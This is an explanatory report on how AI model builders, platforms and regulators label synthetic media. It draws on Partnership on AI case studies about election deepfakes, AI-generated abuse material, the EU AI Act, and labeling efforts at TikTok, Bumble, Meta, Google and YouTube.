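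Requests for images of public figures are the hardest to filter. OpenAI blocked image requests that named politicians such as President Biden. This stops some election fakes, but as PAI pointed out, it also stops satire. A filter on names can't distinguish the two, because the difference often lies in the caption or in where someone posts the picture. Synthesia has more context because it can read the script for a video. PAI asked OpenAI and others with similar filters to explain how they weighed the risk of harm against creative value.

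PAI's election case shows why Builders still use blunt rules. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The voice company ElevenLabs banned the account associated with the recording, but only after the calls had gone out. In Slovakia, a fake recording of the opposition politician Michal Šimečka appeared days before the 2023 election, and nobody has identified its maker or the tool used. PAI thought moderation by the Builder could have prevented the fake, but it also thought the recording probably came from an open-source model, which a Builder can't moderate when people run it on their own computers.

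### Where labels come too late

Two of the November 2024 cases concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which disclosure does little to remedy. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt (2024), in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, explain that most synthetic media do harm through what people believe or do after seeing them, but this material harms the child through its creation and existence, whatever viewers believe. A label may reduce the damage to a victim's reputation, but it doesn't undo the violation, and the people who make the images have little reason to add one.

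Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt still want Builders to put disclosure into generated images in case prevention fails. This would mainly help investigators and platform safety teams, who must work out which images show a real child in need of rescue. That task is getting harder. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) found that the share of sampled AI-made material that looked photorealistic had risen from about 66% to 82.8%. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt add that a label should be hard to put on a genuine photograph, because an abuser could otherwise use it to make investigators think no real child was involved.

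Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, did not assess labels in its case. It examined an openly released image model whose training data had included abuse material, and made three recommendations to Builders:

- They should detect, remove and report such material in their training data.
- They should withdraw models trained on it until they have rebuilt them without it.
- They should also withdraw any model that can produce it until they have added safeguards.

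Thorn wants the Framework to include guidance of this kind, because its practices for Builders did not deal with consent or training data.

Thorn acknowledged that careful work by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who had trained their own versions of the model took the same care. Companies that ignore such guidelines can at least lose their reputations, but Thorn saw no legal liability for doing so and concluded that accountability "will require legislation". In December 2025, Thorn (2025) published a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute that covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation.

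The law can also hinder prevention, because developers may risk prosecution for testing whether a model can produce this material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal for a legal safe harbor for such tests. The proposal fills a gap in Thorn's third recommendation, since a company can't reliably withdraw unsafe models if it is afraid to test them.

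*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) recommends that US states clarify what schools must report when children misuse AI tools against classmates, and that states put behavioral help before punishment for those children.

### What European law now requires

For ordinary synthetic media, the European Union has turned part of the Framework into law. Article 50 of its AI Act, whose duties began to apply in August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Organizations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did so. If the work is evidently artistic or satirical, they may disclose this in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment, which is close to what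 Respeecher's customers wanted.

The European Commission has also published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies carry out these duties. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) announced the company's support for the Code on June 11, 2026. OpenAI, one of hundreds of contributors to the Code, asked that it be applied flexibly enough to reflect the limits of current techniques.

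Text will test that flexibility, because the Act covers it and the Framework does not. In August 2024 OpenAI said it had a highly accurate text watermark that could survive paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by translating the text or having another AI model reword it. OpenAI also worried that the watermark might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language, and that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across large volumes of text. On October 5, 2026, it announced it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the Act.

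## How platforms label AI content, and where labels fell short

Social media platforms are responsible for turning a Builder's signals into visible notices, and they host files from many tools they don't control. They have to decide which uses of AI to label, find the posts that contain them, and choose words that viewers will understand.

### How much AI calls for a label

TikTok started asking users to label their AI content in 2023. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* describes a toggle for anything "wholly generated or significantly edited" with generative AI. In August, Tubefilter (2023) reported that people who ignored the toggle risked losing their videos. TikTok applied the rule to "realistic scenes" but did not make clear what counted as one.

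One difficulty for TikTok was deciding which AI-edited videos needed a label. The word "significantly" suggests measuring how much of a video AI has changed, but that is a poor guide to whether the video misleads people. A color filter changes every frame and misleads hardly anyone, while swapping one word in a politician's speech can reverse its meaning.

Partnership on AI (PAI) prefers to ask whether an edit is material, meaning it changes what the audience should conclude. Its example of a material edit is an astronaut shown walking on the moon without a helmet, which might persuade someone that people can breathe in space. Using AI to bring out the stars in a photograph of space isn't material, and may make the picture more accurate.

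In its November 2024 recommendations, Partnership on AI (PAI) listed three typical material uses: content about elections and current events, photorealistic content, and edits that show people doing or saying things they didn't. The second category is much broader than content that misleads people about something important, since it would include a photorealistic image of a bowl of fruit. PAI also accepts that context can change whether a use is material. Color correction usually isn't material, but it is if it changes a politician's skin color.

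YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* similarly requires creators to disclose realistic content and meaningful changes, but not unrealistic content or minor edits.

All these rules depend on users knowing when they have used AI. One platform told PAI that many of its users didn't know they had made an edit that would trigger a label. This is plausible because editing apps now build AI into ordinary tools for removing a blemish or a passer-by. People who want to deceive will leave the toggle off on purpose. Platforms therefore also need their own way to find AI content.

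### Finding it, and telling fraud from vanity

TikTok and the dating app Bumble told Partnership on AI that they wanted more metadata and watermarks from Builders. Bumble's case study explains in more detail why a platform has trouble labeling AI content alone.

Partnership on AI's *How Bumble is preventing malicious AI-generated dating profiles* (2024) describes how the app checks that members are who they appear to be. A member takes a selfie copying a pose that Bumble picks at random from a set of 100. Software and human moderators compare the selfie with the profile pictures, and a member who passes gets a blue badge. This worked for years because a scammer with someone else's photographs was unlikely to have one in the right pose.

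In the second half of 2022, Bumble noticed more attempts to verify fake profiles with AI-generated images, and some succeeded. Members trust verified profiles more, so a fake profile does more damage with a badge than without one.

Bumble also had to consider members who use AI without intending to defraud anyone. It gave the example of a photo altered to show the member somewhere they had never been, which it considered non-malicious and wanted to allow as self-expression. But Gadget Pilipinas (2024) reports that 71% of respondents to a Bumble survey thought that using AI pictures of yourself in places you had never visited counted as catfishing, which means attracting people with a false identity.

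Even a perfect AI detector would not distinguish a scammer's synthetic picture from a member's synthetic picture of themselves on an imaginary beach. Bumble also called reliable detection "almost impossible, even to human eyes".

Bumble therefore asked the biggest image generators to attach C2PA records by default. It argued that a missing record would then be stronger evidence that someone had removed it on purpose. This argument has the same weakness as Adobe's hope that people will look twice at images without credentials, because many of those images are ordinary photographs. Bumble recognized that, at the time, a missing record proved nothing. It also believed that most synthetic images were made with traditional editing software, and a watermark added by AI generators would not catch those images.

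Shifting its focus from pictures to behavior helped Bumble most in detecting scammers. It trained models on scammers' IP addresses, devices, swiping speed, message counts and the frequency of reports from other members. These signals reveal scammers whatever tool made their photographs. Bumble later said that in its own tests, its Deception Detector tool helped to automatically block 95% of the accounts identified as spam or scams. That figure excludes any fake accounts that went unidentified.

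Bumble's policy changed in the same direction. Its 2023 guidelines forbid using "artificially generated photos" to deceive others and require at least one photo that clearly shows the member's full face. A rule against deception suits a dating app better than a ban on all AI-generated photos. In July 2024, Bumble also gave members a way to report AI-generated photos and videos.

### Meta's label and the photographers

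Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied on the kind of signal that TikTok and Bumble had asked for, but ran into a different problem. In May 2024, it began labeling posts "Made with AI" when its software found industry-standard markers in a file's metadata. Photo editing programs can add these markers when someone uses an AI tool even for a small repair, so the label could appear on photos that had only been retouched.

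Photographers soon found Meta's "Made with AI" label on pictures they had taken with a camera. HotHardware's *Meta Backtracks On Made With AI Labels For Real Photos* recounts a test by the photography site PetaPixel, in which using AI to remove a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label. The metadata correctly showed that AI had been used, but most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that the scene had never been in front of a camera.

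Meta conceded that its labels did not always match people's expectations or provide enough context. On July 1, Meta announced that the label would read "AI info", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains that the new wording was meant to cover content made or edited with AI.

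Meta's "AI info" label is harder to call wrong because it is vague. Viewers have to tap it to learn whether AI generated the whole picture or only removed some dust. MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools* reports that in September 2024 Meta moved the label into a menu for content that users had only edited with AI, but kept it on the post itself for images that AI had generated entirely.

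This addressed the photographers' complaint, but it based the label's placement on whether AI had edited or generated the image, rather than on whether the use of AI was material. Under the September rule, a real photograph of a crime scene with a politician added by AI would have its label in the menu, while an AI-generated cartoon dragon would have a label in plain view.

Meta's rule for advertisements is better because it makes the label more prominent when viewers might mistake an AI-generated person for a real one. Meta (2025) says that if its own advertising tools add a photorealistic AI-generated person, the label appears beside the word "Sponsored" instead of behind the menu.

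### What LinkedIn and Google tell users instead

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, shows users some of the C2PA record itself. The record can hold many technical details, few of which mean much to someone scrolling through a feed. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* explains that engineers had to work out which details would help, and that subtle changes of wording could affect how people interpreted those details. *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems* (Kahn, 2024) cites LinkedIn's experience as evidence for the claim in its title.

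Google did user research before settling on its disclosures for YouTube, Search and Google Ads. It looked at how prominent a label should be, what other information people needed, and how to keep them from misreading the label. Partnership on AI reports that two side effects influenced the decision on prominence.

One risk of labeling only some AI content is the implied authenticity effect, where people assume that everything without a label is real. Each fake that the platform misses may then look more believable than it would have with no labels at all.

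The other is the liar's dividend, Adobe's worry that guilty people will dismiss real recordings as fake. In an example from India in PAI's election case, someone asked a local startup to make a deepfake out of an authentic and potentially embarrassing video of a politician, so that the politician could claim the real video was fake.

A platform that labels too little AI content implies that the fakes it missed are real, while too many labels, or overly prominent ones, may teach people to doubt everything, so changing the number of labels can't avoid both problems. Google concluded that labels that only indicate whether something is AI can make people worse at judging what to trust. It still recommends prominent labels where deception could do serious harm. In other cases, it wants users to be able to check where an image came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared, which its "About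 this image" feature helps them do.

These questions also help people spot misleading posts that involve no AI. If someone posts a real photograph of an old flood as today's news, an AI label wouldn't apply, but the photograph's date would show that the post is misleading. PAI's other cases support Google's concern. Many people take an AI label to mean that the content is false, when the platform only meant to describe how it was made.

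### Three election recordings

Labeling is harder when someone wants to deceive. In its own case study, Partnership on AI compared synthetic recordings of politicians' voices from three elections.

In Slovakia, a fake recording had Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, discussing how to buy votes from the Roma minority. It came out during the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak law forbids campaigning, so his party could do little to rebut it. Whoever made it had no reason to label it, but a platform could have, since Šimečka's team ran the recording through an ElevenLabs classifier that identified the voice as synthetic. A quick label would probably have helped, especially while the party had to stay quiet. Progressive Slovakia lost, but nobody knows whether the recording affected the result.

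PAI suggested going further and advising platforms to remove unverified content immediately during such silent periods. This seems too strong, because a genuine recording of a candidate buying votes would also be unverified in its first hours, and removing it would protect the candidate until the polls closed. Labeling the recording as unverified would be less risky.

Imran Khan, the leader of the party Tehreek-e-Insaf, was in jail when results came in from Pakistan's February 2024 election. His party released a video in which a synthetic copy of his voice thanked supporters for voting, over old footage of him speaking. Text in the corner read "4th authorized AI voice of Imran Khan". PAI criticized this label because it was in English although the voice spoke Urdu, and because anyone who only listened would have missed it. PAI wants disclosures in the language of the content, and spoken disclosures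 for synthetic audio.

The cloned voice of President Biden reached New Hampshire voters by telephone, where no label could be displayed. Only the people behind the call could have disclosed that it was synthetic. NBC News reported that Steve Kramer, a Democratic strategist working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned it. Kramer described it as civil disobedience meant to draw attention to the dangers of AI, but a disclosure at the end of the call would also have served that aim. It helped that Biden's staff, unlike Šimečka's party, were free to deny the call in public. The US Federal Communications Commission later banned AI-generated voices in robocalls.

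### Must a politician agree?

Neither Biden nor Šimečka had consented to the use of his likeness. PAI does not think the lack of consent alone made the recordings wrong, because, like WITNESS, it wants to protect satire. It holds that democratic societies give public figures less control over their likeness than private citizens have, but that others still should not use that likeness to deceive voters.

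The line is hard to apply. PAI imagines a satirist who makes a deepfake of Biden in the Oval Office, mocking his gaffes and touching on how to vote. The video could be a fair joke, but someone could also use the joke as cover for sending voters to the wrong place. PAI suggests a special label for synthetic politicians as a possible answer, designed not to spoil the story. A label is more useful than a consent requirement because few politicians would approve a good parody, but a malicious creator would ignore either one.

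PAI assumed that Khan had consented to the use of his synthetic voice because his party distributed the video and the text called the voice authorized. But anyone can add that text to a fake. A party that plans to use a synthetic voice repeatedly would do better to sign its videos so that journalists can check where they came from. PAI also asked whether a politician who agrees to the making of such a recording has also agreed to its distribution, but did not answer the question.

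### A burning flag and a messaging app

In May 2024, weeks before South Africa's general election, the main opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, ran an advertisement showing the national flag burning. The president called the advertisement treasonous. The nonprofit Code for Africa argued in its case study that the party should have disclosed that the flag was synthetic. According to PAI's summary, disclosure would have kept attention on the party's message that life would get worse under the ruling party.

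Here the Creator was a known organization with a reputation to protect, so it was realistic to ask for disclosure. It is less clear that AI was involved. In Daily Maverick's *As the elections draw near, it’s time to ask political parties* (2024), William Bird and Thandi Smith of Media Monitoring Africa asked a senior executive at a digital advertising company whether AI was used. He replied that the flag was made with "stock-standard animation tools" and that AI would have done it better. The label "computer-generated flag" would have been true whether or not he was right, but "AI-generated" would have been false if he was.

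A caption would have corrected anyone who thought the party had burned a real flag. It would probably have done little to satisfy people who objected to the image itself, and the president's reaction suggests that many did. Partnership on AI's modest claim that disclosure "could have helped mitigate harm" seems about right.

The nonprofit Meedan makes Check, a tool that lets people on closed messaging apps such as WhatsApp send suspicious content to journalists and civil society groups. Meedan worked with three organizations in South Asia and found misleading content about gender that contained synthetic elements. PAI thinks that disclosure could have helped the researchers identify the synthetic elements sooner. But the label would have had to come from uncooperative Creators who were spreading misleading material on purpose, or from a signal that the Builder had put in the file. A label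 also might not have spared the targets much harm, since a picture can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake.

Meedan's recommendations depend less on labels. Meedan wants platforms to give researchers more access to data, screen content better and set up local channels for community groups to report harm. Someone who speaks the language and knows the people involved can often recognize an attack that a distant moderator would miss.

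### PAI's advice

PAI concluded from these cases that platforms should give context beyond whether something is AI-generated, including who made it, where it came from and what tools they used. Leibowicz and Cardona would extend this to authentic material. That would weaken the implied authenticity effect, because a real photograph would then carry its own history instead of having no label. They recommend prominent labels for high-risk content and subtle ones for the rest.

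PAI also wants a shared threshold for material edits, so that platforms don't differ on whether the same video needs a label. It admits that a complete definition is probably impossible, so it proposes showing people the media's history and letting them decide whether a change matters. This would also leave less power with a few companies, but it would be difficult for people who look at a post for only a couple of seconds.

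PAI's third recommendation is public education, which it says all the case studies supported. It wants funding for lasting campaigns in local languages and suggests using trusted civic places such as libraries. The advice is sensible but the least tested of the three. PAI observed in March 2024 that people who call for education rarely describe how it would work or what effect it has.

### Where labeling stands now

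According to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), the platform requires labels on realistic AI content, runs its own detection models and reads C2PA records. It was also about to add invisible watermarks that only TikTok can read, as a backup for labels lost when a video is re-uploaded. Viewers can see whether a label came from the creator, TikTok's detection or a TikTok tool. By November 2025, these methods had helped to label over 1.3 billion videos. TikTok did not say how many AI videos had gone unlabeled, so that total doesn't show how well the system works.

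Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, independently tested whether platforms labeled AI-generated posts. TikTok labeled the videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos. Pinterest did best with AI images but labeled only 55% of them. With so many left unlabeled, implied authenticity could do harm, because users may assume that an image without a label is real. PAI's Claire Leibowicz responded by calling for "rigorous verification" and asking companies to explain any technical obstacles openly.

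Companies store their signals in different places, which is one obstacle to labeling. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media, describes a study Indicator published in March 2026, in which Instagram recognized some images from Meta's own generator as AI but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta's generator had marked the images in a standard metadata field that those platforms evidently weren't reading. Bumble and TikTok had asked Builders for signals, and Meta, the Builder in this case, had supplied one.

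Labeling can also fail when the same company owns both the AI generator and the platform. beSpacific's *YouTube stops hiding its AI labels* reports that in April 2026 Indicator found YouTube had failed to label half of the test videos made with Veo, Google's own video generator. YouTube has since announced that it will automatically detect and label significant photorealistic AI use, and will show the label on or directly below the video instead of in the description.

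Indicator's tests measure whether a label appears, not whether people notice or believe it. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that TikTok users often put their disclosures in a long list of hashtags, and that Instagram's web version showed no AI label. PAI's election case cites research by Google's Jigsaw unit suggesting that labels give useful context but may not be the best way to help people judge accuracy.

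In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views, and Meta did not review it even though six users reported it. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes the March 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board ruled that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, which Meta reserves for content that could deceive people on important matters.

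The Board found that Meta applied even its ordinary "AI info" label to a video only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or someone escalated the post to Meta's policy staff, which seldom happened. It told Meta to apply high-risk labels far more often, attach Content Credentials to the output of its own AI tools, and show those credentials clearly to users. It noted that during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela, people passed off fakes as real and dismissed real footage as fake.

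Meta never labeled the Haifa video. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated the accounts, disabled three of them for inauthentic behavior and abusing engagement, and removed the page along with the video. Bumble had caught scammers in a similar way, by looking at what their accounts did.
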